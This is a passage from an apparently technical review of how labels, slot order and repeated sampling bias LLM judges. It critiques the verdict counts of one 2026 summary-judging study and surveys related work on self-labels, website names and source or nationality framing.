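Balanced slots also make the expected presence effect zero for same-model pairs when there are no ties. The two texts are exchangeable, so if each appears equally often in each slot, swapping the labels is equivalent to swapping the candidates' numbers. Candidate 1's expected share under the flipped labelling therefore equals candidate 2's expected share under the original one, so F = 1 − T. Since B is 1/2, the expected presence effect is (T + 1 − T)/2 − 1/2 = 0.

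This holds for any judge, however strong its preference for a slot. So if a same-model experiment shows a large presence effect, "candidate 1" probably means more than an arbitrary number. The verdicts may refer to the first summary in the prompt, for example, or the order may not have been random in practice.

The order in which a judge sees two texts can have a large effect on its verdict. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to compare versions of a chatbot's answer that differed in where an advertisement appeared. Each judge made every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. A consistent judge should change "A" to "B" or "B" to "A" and leave a tie as a tie. The swap error is the share of verdicts that break this rule. It averaged 31.4% across the eight judges and ranged from 24.4% for Grok-4.1 to about 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

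Swap error also varied with the question. When the advertisements carried a "sponsored" marker, GPT-5.4 had a swap error of 12.7% when asked which version read more naturally, but 51.6% when asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click. Versions that differ mainly in the position of one advertisement are close in quality, like two summaries from one model, so a label experiment may well show the same instability. With errors this large, changes of order could produce many of the reversals that an experimenter might attribute to the labels.

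### Net shifts and individual flips

A judge can have a high swap error without favoring either slot overall. When asked which version was better overall, GPT-5.4 chose the first version in 49.4% of its choices when the advertisement carried the marker and in 49.0% when it didn't, yet its swap errors were 13.1% and 23.3%. It stuck with the first slot in some comparisons and the second in others, about equally often. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the first version only 37.2% of the time with the marker and 35.3% without it, so more of its errors probably favored the second slot.

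The same distinction applies to labels, because LDS and the meaning and presence effects are all net shifts. If labels raise candidate 1's count from 50 to 80 in 100 comparisons, 30 verdicts may have changed, all in its favor, or 50 may have changed in its favor and 20 against it. From the totals alone, we can conclude only that between 30 and 70 verdicts changed.

A ranking of models depends mostly on the net shift, since opposite errors tend to cancel, but the number of flips matters to someone who relies on a single verdict. If a label reversed 25 verdicts in each direction out of 100 comparisons, the totals would stay the same even though half the outcomes had changed.

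McNemar's test uses the individual flips to judge whether a net shift could be due to chance. Ai and colleagues use it to compare the accuracy of two judges on the same material, and the arithmetic also works for one judge under two conditions. Ignore the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. Let a be the number of verdicts that moved towards candidate 1 and b the number that moved away from it. If the change of condition had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so a and b should be similar. The test statistic, with a small correction for using whole numbers, is:

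χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

The statistic would exceed about 3.84 less than 5% of the time by chance. Suppose candidate 1 wins 500 of 1,000 blind comparisons and 530 labeled ones. If 30 verdicts switched to candidate 1 and none switched away, the statistic is 29²/30, or about 28, which is strong evidence of an effect. If 280 switched to it and 250 switched away, the statistic is 29²/530, or about 1.6, which is not strong evidence. Both cases have the same totals, so other people can't run the test if an experimenter publishes only totals. When only a few verdicts flip, an exact calculation with coin-flip probabilities is safer than this approximation.

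Comparing the blind and original conditions tests the combined effect of the label's meaning and its presence, and both invented judges would fail this test given enough pairs. Comparing the original and flipped labels isolates the effect of meaning, and only the label-following judge would show a systematic change.

### Repeating the same prompt

Some verdicts flip even when nothing in the prompt has changed. Yagubyan measured this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The flip rate for a question is the share of trials that depart from the most common verdict:

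flip rate = 1 − (trials with the most common verdict / all trials)

The flip rate averaged 13.6% over both judges. The median was much lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%. Rates can exceed 50% because ties are a third possible outcome.

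The flip rate measures how often a trial differs from the majority verdict, so it understates how often two trials differ from each other. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate f, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 24% when f is 14%. Yagubyan's reading of the average, that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun, is therefore too low. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers across trials, so some of the flips may come from order rather than random sampling. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and both judges came from one company.

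A judge's verdict can change between identical runs, which matters most when counting flips. If 25% of verdicts change when labels are added, the labels may have had little effect, because 24% might have changed without them. The experimenter can measure this baseline by running the blind prompt twice and counting how many verdicts differ. Net shifts are less affected because, when labels have no effect, random flips go in both directions equally often on average. They make a net shift harder to detect but don't systematically create one.

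Running the judge at temperature 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining flips come from small variations in how OpenAI's servers process requests. Repeating trials also helps. A single trial matched the majority verdict of all 50 about 87% of the time, three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials.

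A majority vote discards information about the size of a label's effect. If a label raises the probability that a judge picks candidate 1 from 55% to 90%, the majority verdict stays the same, while a rise from 49% to 51% can reverse it. It's better to compare the share of trials that candidate 1 wins in each condition.

Fifty verdicts on one pair of summaries give a precise estimate for that pair but little information about other pairs, so repeated trials cannot replace testing more pairs. The uncertainty in an average label effect should therefore be estimated from the variation between pairs, for instance by resampling whole pairs together with all their verdicts. Song and colleagues similarly resample whole user requests when they estimate how strongly agents prefer each website.

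Tapwal and colleagues ran their judges locally at temperature 0, which should avoid much of the variation that Yagubyan found. However, they report no confidence intervals or variation between repeated runs. Their tables give only total verdicts for each condition, which are enough to calculate net shifts and to separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of its presence, but not to run McNemar's test.

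## The 2026 experiment with two summaries from one model

Tapwal and colleagues showed five judges 1,000 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in each pair written by one model. Adding labels changed the verdicts far more than chance could explain, and the researchers conclude that the judges were following the labels. The flipped condition should test that conclusion, but the paper contains conflicting accounts of what its verdict counts measure, and the result of the test depends on which account is right.

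### Design and published shifts

The judges were five small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the five aren't independent cases. Tapwal and colleagues collected new documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology because the judges had probably seen parts of the standard news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, during training.

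The results below come from the study's basic prompt, the direct-verdict protocol. Two other protocols add more structure to the judging. The table gives the number of "1 beats 2" verdicts per 1,000 comparisons. The counts include no ties, so all the other verdicts were "2 beats 1".

| Judge | Blind | Original labels | Flipped labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
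| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

These counts must come from pairs of summaries written by the same model, although the paper's captions describe "1 beats 2" as a win for an LLM summary over a traditional ML summary. Without labels, the judges split about evenly on these pairs, whereas they picked the LLM summary almost every time when an older program had produced the other one.

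When candidate 1 was labelled "LLM", the published shifts towards it, as shares of all verdicts, were 0.509 for Gemma, 0.390 for Llama, 0.450 for Mistral, 0.290 for Qwen and 0.490 for Zephyr. Tapwal and colleagues argue that differences in quality can't explain these shifts, because the same model wrote both summaries. They conclude that the shifts measure rationalization bias "driven solely by the label framing."

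Even without confidence intervals, the shifts are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Qwen had the smallest, a net gain of 290 verdicts for candidate 1. Its totals imply that at most 540 verdicts switched to candidate 1 and 250 switched away from it. Even with that many switches, McNemar's statistic would be 289²/790, or about 106, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

Displaying the labels changed the verdicts, but a judge that always makes the same choice would produce the same numbers as one that follows the label "LLM". The shifts alone also cannot establish rationalization bias, which depends on the explanations as well.

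### Two ways to read the flipped counts

Flipping the labels moves "LLM" to candidate 2. Mistral returned "1 beats 2" in all 1,000 comparisons under the original labels, and the table shows 1,000 again after the flip. If "1" still means candidate 1, Mistral kept choosing the same candidate after its label changed to "traditional ML", so the labels' meaning did not affect its verdicts. But if "1 beats 2" means that the summary labeled "LLM" won, as the captions suggest, Mistral switched all 1,000 verdicts to follow the label.

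Tapwal and colleagues don't separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of its presence. Applying the formulas for the two effects to their counts gives the following results, which are not in the paper.

| Judge | Meaning effect, if counts track candidates | Presence effect, if counts track candidates | Meaning effect, if counts track labels | Presence effect, if counts track labels |
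|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

If the counts are by candidate, the average meaning effect is 0.03 and the average presence effect is about 0.39. Nearly all of the shift would then come from the presence of labels, and the study's central claim would fail for these judges. If the counts are by label, the averages are about 0.39 for meaning and 0.02 for presence, and the claim holds.

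The zeros for Mistral and Zephyr are weak evidence even if the counts track candidates. Both judges picked candidate 1 every time under both labellings, so their counts could not reveal any preference for the label "LLM". Qwen's zero is more informative because Qwen picked candidate 1 in 750 comparisons under each labelling, and swapping the labels could have raised or lowered that count. Even so, the totals could be equal because individual choices changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

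### How the verdicts were coded

The paper's formal definitions support the reading that "1" and "2" always refer to the same candidates. Under flipped labels, the definitions make "2 beats 1" the verdict that the labels favor, so the numbers must stay with the candidates. The published values of LAO (label-anchoring in outcomes), the fraction of movement in the direction of the label, also fit this reading. For direct verdicts under flipped labels, LAO is about 0, as the formula gives if "1" always means candidate 1. If the counts followed the labels, LAO would be 1 or very close to it for all five judges.

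But when Tapwal and colleagues discuss the flipped counts, they write that direct-verdict judges "continue to favor the label-indicated side." That is true only if "1 beats 2" is a win for the summary labeled "LLM". In the same passage, they write that the candidates' identities stay fixed. In the main text, however, they interpret the LAO values as showing that these judges barely moved towards the misleading labels, which contradicts the claim that the judges followed the flipped labels.

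Tapwal and colleagues report that they randomized the order of the summaries. If they did, the expected presence effect is zero, so candidate 1's counts under the two labellings should add up to about 1,000. They add up to between 1,500 and 2,000, depending on the judge. If the counts track candidates, either something went wrong with the randomization or the two summaries weren't as interchangeable as the design requires.

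If the counts track labels and the order is random, they should be equal under the two labelings, because the summary labeled "LLM" should win equally often whichever candidate it is. The counts are equal for Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr, but not for Gemma (1,000 and 800) or Llama (860 and 760). In 1,000 comparisons, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 40. Reading the counts as tracking labels therefore fits the stated design for three of the five judges, while reading them as tracking candidates fits it for none.

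The counts might instead refer to slots. The prompt calls the two texts "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", so a verdict for "1" means the text shown first. If the experimenters shuffled the texts but never converted the answers back to candidates, the counts show how often the first text won. Each label would have been in the first slot about half the time, so the counts would reveal very little about labels. Usami, Hara and colleagues avoid this problem in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) by converting every answer from a slot to a text before they analyze order effects.

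Models like these have strong slot preferences. *Who Judges Matters* tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and in 55.4% of pairs the preferred text changed when the order changed. Random noise alone is unlikely to produce a rate this high, because two independent choices with the same probabilities differ at most half the time.

Usami and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five judges here, on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements. It never returned a tie. In 58 pairs the same position won in both orders, and in the other two the same answer won.

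This finding doesn't clearly favor the slot reading, though, because Llama chose "1" in only 470 of the 1,000 blind comparisons. If "1" meant the first slot, Llama had almost no overall slot preference until labels appeared, and then had a large one. That is possible, but there is no other evidence for it in the study. If Llama usually favored one slot, random order and verdicts correctly matched to candidates would better explain the even blind split, because the slot preference would then cancel out. But under those conditions, the candidate reading doesn't easily explain the flipped counts.

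### What the placebo badges add

The placebo badges did not identify either summary as the work of an LLM, yet Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr moved almost as far towards "1" as they did with the original labels. Calculated from the counts, the shifts were 0.42 for Gemma (0.46 with the original labels), 0.45 for Mistral (0.45) and 0.41 for Zephyr (0.49). Llama moved about half as far with the placebo badges (0.21) as with the original labels (0.39).

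The placebo result is the best evidence for a presence effect. If an uninformative badge moves Mistral as far as the label "LLM" does, Mistral's original shift can be explained without a preference for LLM authorship. The placebo is also a problem for the label reading, which takes "1 beats 2" to mean that the summary labelled "LLM" won. No summary has that label in the placebo comparison, so on this reading the experimenters would have had to count verdicts by label under the flipped labelling and by candidate or slot under the placebo.

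Qwen is an exception. Its count for "1" fell from 460 to 230 with the badges, although it had risen to 750 with the original labels. The prompt template has the same label fields in both conditions, so a tendency to pick the first summary whenever those fields contain text can't explain both results. Something about the wording of the badges must have affected Qwen's choices.

The badges' wording may have affected the other judges too. The published prompts show where a badge goes but give no example of one, and no condition swaps the badges between the candidates. If candidate 1's badge sounded more impressive, it might have led four judges to favor that candidate and Qwen to disfavor it. That would be an effect of the label's meaning, even though the badges were supposed to have no relevant meaning.

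Random order makes this possibility more important. If the badges were equivalent and each summary was equally likely to come first, candidate 1 should have won about half the time. Counts of 960 and 1,000 suggest that the badges were unequal, that the order was unbalanced, or that "1" refers to the slot. Swapping the badges in both orders would show which explanation is correct.

### Verdicts after a correction

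In the Reveal-After condition, the five judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after they saw the flipped labels corrected. Tapwal and colleagues consider this strong evidence that labels drive revision.

These rates also help with the dispute over the counts. If a judge's verdicts after the correction match those it gives when it sees the original labels from the start, the totals for the two labellings limit how many verdicts can change. For Mistral, no verdict would change if the counts track candidates, because candidate 1 would then have won every comparison under both labellings. If the counts track labels, all 1,000 would change. The other judges' limits follow in the same way. The paper does not include these calculations either.

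| Judge | Published revision rate | Expected if counts track candidates | Expected if counts track labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 20% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 10–38% | 62–90% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 0–50% | 50–100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 0% | 100% |

Every published rate is closer to the range for labels, and the rates for Llama and Qwen fall inside it. This is the best evidence in the study that the judges followed the labels. If the counts track candidates, Mistral chose candidate 1 every time under either labelling, then switched away from it in 76% of cases after being told it was the LLM summary.

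However, the comparison assumes that the judge reads the corrected labels as if for the first time, not as a hint that its earlier verdict was wrong. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) separately measured the effects of asking a judge again and of challenging its verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of answers and then had to reconsider. None of the 200 verdicts changed after a neutral request, but 49% changed when the judge was challenged with an argument for the answer it had rejected, and 74% changed when the challenge included being told that outside experts disagreed.

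A judge can also reverse its verdict without accepting the content of the challenge. In a further test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenge would support without regard to the judge's first verdict. The judges still changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the supported answer no more often than after a neutral request. The small judges in the label experiment might also have reversed their verdicts because they were corrected, and not because they preferred the summary newly labeled "LLM".

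The published rates are weak evidence that judges tend to reverse their choice after any correction. If the counts track labels, the meaning effect is half as large for Qwen as for Zephyr, yet their revision rates are 83% and 82%. A general tendency to reverse would explain this similarity, though five judges are too few to establish it. The study has no baseline for judges that answer again under unchanged labels. The two GPT-4o models can't supply one, because their stability under a neutral request may not extend to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

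### Published values that do not match the counts

Four of the five published shifts for the original labels equal the differences between the counts, but Gemma's doesn't. Its counts rise from 540 to 1,000, a shift of 0.460, while the published shift is 0.509, which would require a blind count of 491. Gemma's published neutrality deviation of 0.018 also implies a split of 491 to 509, whereas a blind count of 540 would give 0.080. However, Gemma's placebo shift of 0.420 matches a blind count of 540. Tapwal and colleagues seem to have used two different blind counts for Gemma. The meaning effect is the same with either, because the blind count cancels in the formula.

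The flipped-label shifts are a larger problem. The published values are 0.240 for Gemma, 0.230 for Llama, 0.250 for Mistral, 0.250 for Qwen and 0.210 for Zephyr, and the caption describes them as movement towards candidate 2. If the counts are for candidates, the judges moved towards candidate 1, by between 0.26 and 0.49. If the counts are for labels, the judges moved towards candidate 2, but only Llama's shift of 0.23 matches its published value, while the others are 0.34 for Gemma, 0.55 for Mistral, 0.21 for Qwen and 0.51 for Zephyr.

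These published shifts don't settle the question either, even with the flipped counts set aside. If the movement was towards candidate 2, as in the caption, the meaning effects would be between 0.27 and 0.35 and the presence effects no larger than 0.14. If it was towards candidate 1, as the formal definition implies, the meaning effects would be no larger than 0.14 and the presence effects between 0.27 and 0.35. The flipped "LLM" label was on candidate 2, so movement towards candidate 2 would be towards that label, although Tapwal and colleagues call the movement a modest correction away from the misleading cue.

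Two of the placebo values are impossible given the counts. For Llama, the reported gains are 0.180 for candidate 1 and 0.084 for candidate 2, but without ties one candidate can gain only what the other loses. For Qwen, the counts show no ties and a shift of 0.230 towards "2", whereas the published result is a shift of 0.270 into ties, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as partial immunity to the badges.

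The counts may not be exact. Of the 20 in the table, 14 are below 1,000, and all 14 are multiples of ten, which would almost never happen with exact counts. Tapwal and colleagues may have rounded them, or scaled up results from a smaller number of comparisons. Rounding to the nearest ten would hardly matter. If the results came from only 100 comparisons, the main shifts would still be too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Llama's 86 and 76 wins could be.

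### Labels on identical summaries

Tapwal and colleagues also gave the judges two copies of the same summary, one labeled "LLM" and the other "traditional ML". Each judge returned ties in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons. Of the 89 other verdicts across all five judges, 47 favored the copy labeled "LLM" and 42 favored the other. If the judges preferred LLM authorship strongly enough to decide every comparison between two different summaries, and that preference operated here at all, the split should have been much less even.

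They infer that the earlier shifts reflect susceptibility to cues rather than an inherent preference for either label. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the original labels pulled verdicts towards the LLM side. A judge with no preference between the two labels should not favour either, unless the labels work through their presence or position. It is safer to infer only that the large shifts seem to require at least a slight difference between the texts, since labels have little effect when the texts are identical. Such a difference may let a judge treat one summary as better, or it may only make a tie less obvious.

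The paper doesn't specify which protocol produced these ties. The direct-verdict judges returned no ties in 20,000 comparisons of different summaries, even though human annotators called more than 90% of a sample of pairs ties. Tapwal and colleagues write that the direct protocol forces a choice, but their published prompt offers "Tie" as an answer. If the software rejected ties, the identical-summary test must have used a different protocol, and its results wouldn't show how labels affect direct verdicts.

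The direct protocol could also have produced both results. In experiments by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts and on none of the 60 near-equal pairs. A judge can therefore rate exact copies as tied and still choose a winner whenever the wording differs.

The methods section describes a more useful test, which changes one summary's label while keeping its text and its opponent fixed. But the results it cites for this test come from comparing two identical copies. If the opponent had been a different summary, the relabelled summary could have gained or lost wins, and its number of wins under each label would have shown how much its own label mattered.

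### Records that would decide the question

Adding labels greatly changed the direct verdicts, but we can't tell from the totals whether the judges followed the labels' meaning. The placebo counts suggest that the presence of a label mattered, while the revision rates suggest that its meaning did, and each result has another plausible explanation. To decide between presence and meaning, we would need a record of each comparison showing which text was in each slot, which label was beside it, what the judge wrote and how the software classified the answer.

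The judge's original answers matter because software can misread them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judging run in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to make no mistakes on a set of trivia questions. The researchers had already seen it give wrong answers, and they found that their software searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the software counted every incorrect answer as correct. The researchers had saved the transcripts, so they could grade them again without repeating the experiment.

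Badly formatted answers can cause a similar problem. When Usami and colleagues tested a local version of Devstral Small 2, 211 of its 612 answers broke the required format, and they reported no results for that judge. If software recorded "1 beats 2" for every answer it couldn't read, it could produce a count of 1,000 even if the judge had no preference. Tapwal and colleagues published no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the totals.

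Knowing how often each judge picked the summary labeled "LLM" under the flipped labelling would be enough to settle the main dispute. For Mistral, that number is 1,000 if the published counts track labels, 0 if they track candidates, and about 500 if they track slots and the order was random.

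## Label effects in other judges and tasks

Other experiments give a judge the same text under different labels and report which label was used, so they can show whether a label's meaning matters. They also test newer and larger models than the five in the summary experiment, with labels such as "your own selection" or the name of a website or country.

### The judge's own work and another model's

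*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* has the cleanest design. Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored selections of story elements on originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the elements depend on each other) and tellability (whether the story would be worth telling). Each pair, matched on blind scores, contained one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge scored each selection three times under the label "your own selection" and three times under the label "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The judges made 4,800 evaluations in total.

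The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale compared with the "other" label, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. The judges' own selections and those of other models averaged 4.92 and 4.91 under the "own" label, and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label. The label's effect was larger for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

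*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also reports how far each judge's scores moved from its blind scores under each label. The last two columns of the table show the meaning and presence effects, which are calculated from those shifts and are not in the paper.

| Judge | Shift with "own" label | Shift with "other" label | Meaning effect | Presence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
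| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.17 | +0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.15 | +0.13 |
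| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.10 | −0.29 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The study's statistical model assumes the label affects every judge equally, which makes the average effect look more certain than it is. If we treat the ten judges as a sample of possible judges, the 95% interval for the average effect is about 0.31 to 0.55 points.

The study groups the judges by pattern. Six inflate scores under the "own" label and deflate them under the "other" label. Claude and DeepSeek only inflate, GPT-5.5 only deflates, and Llama deflates under both labels. But Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 have about the same meaning effect as Mistral and Grok, two of the six, and differ from them mainly in presence effect. Claude may still be biased against other models' work, because a general rise in its scores when labels appeared could have hidden a penalty.

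The blind baseline is the weakest part of the design. The researchers used the same blind scores to match the pairs and to measure the shifts, so chance errors in those scores affect both. Kimi, for example, rated its own selections more than a point higher on average than other models' selections. A closely matched pair will therefore often include one of Kimi's selections that happened to score low or a rival's that happened to score high. On a second scoring, Kimi's would tend to rise and the rival's to fall, even without labels. The labeled prompt also tells the judge that the selection was meant to be the most useful one for writing a story, which the blind prompt doesn't mention. Scoring the matched pairs again with a neutral version of that statement would give a better baseline.

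Neither problem should affect the 0.43-point difference, which comes from comparing the two labels on the same selections. But the pairs include fewer independent texts than their number suggests, because each model made only 30 selections and the 40 pairs per judge must reuse some of them.

Judging story elements is unusual, so the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals on three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10 on a review form, and the researchers formed 85 pairs whose blind overall scores differed by at most half a point. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It lowered feasibility by 0.116 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. True authorship again had no significant effect.

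The overall effect was about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story elements. The fall in feasibility scores also shows that the label does more than make a judge generous. This may be because a judge that considers a proposal more novel also expects it to be harder to carry out, but the experiment doesn't test this.

These are scores for single texts, whereas the summary experiment asked for a choice between two. A small change in scores can produce a large change in choices when two texts score similarly. Suppose a judge's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5. If two equally good texts differ by 0.43 points on average because of their labels, the one labeled as the judge's own will score higher about 73% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it will score higher about 94% of the time. A judge may also behave differently when given both texts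 together, so it's better to measure choices directly.

### The name of a website

Song and colleagues studied 12 models acting as search agents, which handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. To find comparable items, the researchers had a language model that couldn't see website names check which of the user's requirements each result met. It agreed with individual human annotators on 85% to 89% of these checks, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

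Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas, even among items that met the same requirements. All 12 agents preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. The items could still differ in ways the requirements don't cover, such as the quality of their descriptions, but swapping the displayed names removes that problem.

In all 36 combinations of model and area, the agents chose an item more often when it displayed a preferred website, and the difference was significant in 33. Averaged over the 12 models, the gap was 39 percentage points for products, 14 for papers and 11 for hotels. Dividing these gaps by two gives label-meaning effects of about 20, 7 and 6 points.

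A model's sensitivity to labels in one area was a poor guide to its sensitivity in another. GPT-5.4-nano had the smallest gap of any model for products, at 19.2 points, but the largest for hotels, at 24.1. Llama-4-Scout had a gap of 48.8 points for products and only 2.5 for hotels. It is therefore risky to call a judge resistant to labels after testing it on only one task.

The gaps are probably larger than they would be for two randomly chosen websites, because Song and colleagues paired a preferred website with an avoided one in every swap. The experiment shows that displayed names contribute to these preferences, but it does not measure how much a typical name matters.

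In ordinary searches, agents' preference for certain websites could outweigh a real difference between items. The comparison used pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. They chose it 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% when both websites were neutral. Each item kept its own website's name in these searches, so other differences between the websites' listings may have contributed.

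In another test, restoring hidden web addresses and website names raised the preference score of preferred websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered the score of avoided websites by 5.9. In 9 of 11 models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

### How a preference for a name can arise

Song and colleagues also created such a preference from scratch. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The products carried the names of invented shops. A particular shop's name appeared on the better product in 80%, 50% or 20% of the 5,000 pairs, depending on the version of the training data.

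The researchers then tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements. Models trained on the 80% version chose the favored shop 70% to 75% of the time, and models trained on the 20% version chose it 25% to 29% of the time. Training with an even split left the rate near 50%. The answers marked correct in training depended only on the products, so the models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut even though training never rewarded them for preferring a shop.

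The same method can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal pairs. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. This suggests checking a judge's training data for source names that appear more often with the better answers. Balancing the data stops the judge from learning to rely on the name, though it may also remove accurate information about the sources.

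Agents can also use a shop's name to fill in missing information. When a user set a price limit but a listing gave no price, some agents justified choosing a preferred shop by assuming that it was usually cheap. The researchers tested three remedies on five models, using pairs of products, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. Without any remedy, the models chose the product from the preferred shop 69% to 96% of the time.

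Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered this rate by 2.8 points (Qwen3.5-27B) to 28.3 points (Tulu-3-8B). Telling the models that the web address had no relation to the price changed it by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap lowered it by 7.4 to 22.5 points. This instruction works by adding an opposite bias, so its writer must already know which shop the model avoids, and the claim about price could be false. Supplying the missing fact is the better remedy when that fact is available. With the price supplied, Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop's product more than 93% of the time, so assumptions about price explain little of its preference.

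### Human and AI labels

The labels in the summary experiment described a kind of author, and other studies have compared the labels "human" and "AI". In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models how much they trusted the same content under each label. Both groups trusted it more when it was labeled as human-written. Eye-tracking showed that the people relied heavily on the label. The models were also less certain of their judgments under AI labels, as measured by the scores they convert into next-word probabilities.

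The researchers then examined the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some parts of its input while processing others. Attention was denser on the label than on the content, and this difference was greater for human labels than for AI labels. However, a part of the prompt can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer, so the change in trust when only the label differs is better evidence of the label's influence. The attention results at most suggest how that influence occurs.

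Sun, Ma and colleagues found that people trusted health information from language models more than information from humans, but trusted information more when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI. They varied both the true source and the displayed label in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. If training data contain judgments like these, a model could learn the same reliance on labels. *Label Effects* raises this possibility cautiously. The invented-shop experiment shows that preference training can teach a model to rely on a name, although the experiment didn't involve human trust.

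The preference for human labels can also be tiny. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one of them blind, giving 192,000 ratings. These figures come from the May 2025 preprint, and *Science Advances* published the study that November.

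Compared with the blind condition, attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok. For o3-mini, it raised agreement by 0.60 points, and the label "a person" raised it by 0.67. These effects are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but few would matter to anyone using the ratings. Average agreement in the blind condition was above 90%, which left little room for a label to raise it.

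Models may also be less susceptible than people to label effects. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models. The task may explain part of the difference between these studies, because a fallacy is something definite to find in the text, and a judge of trust has nothing comparable to look for.

### Nationality and the meaning of the question

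Germani and Spitale found much larger effects when the label named a country. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points across all topics, compared with the blind condition. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not significant.

One of the statements called for recognizing Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok lowered its score for a statement favoring universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA", giving as its reason that the statement didn't fit the American system.

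Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to agree with their government and then judge the statement from that perspective. This fits the results better than general hostility to Chinese authors. For example, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people, and slightly less when they were attributed to Americans.

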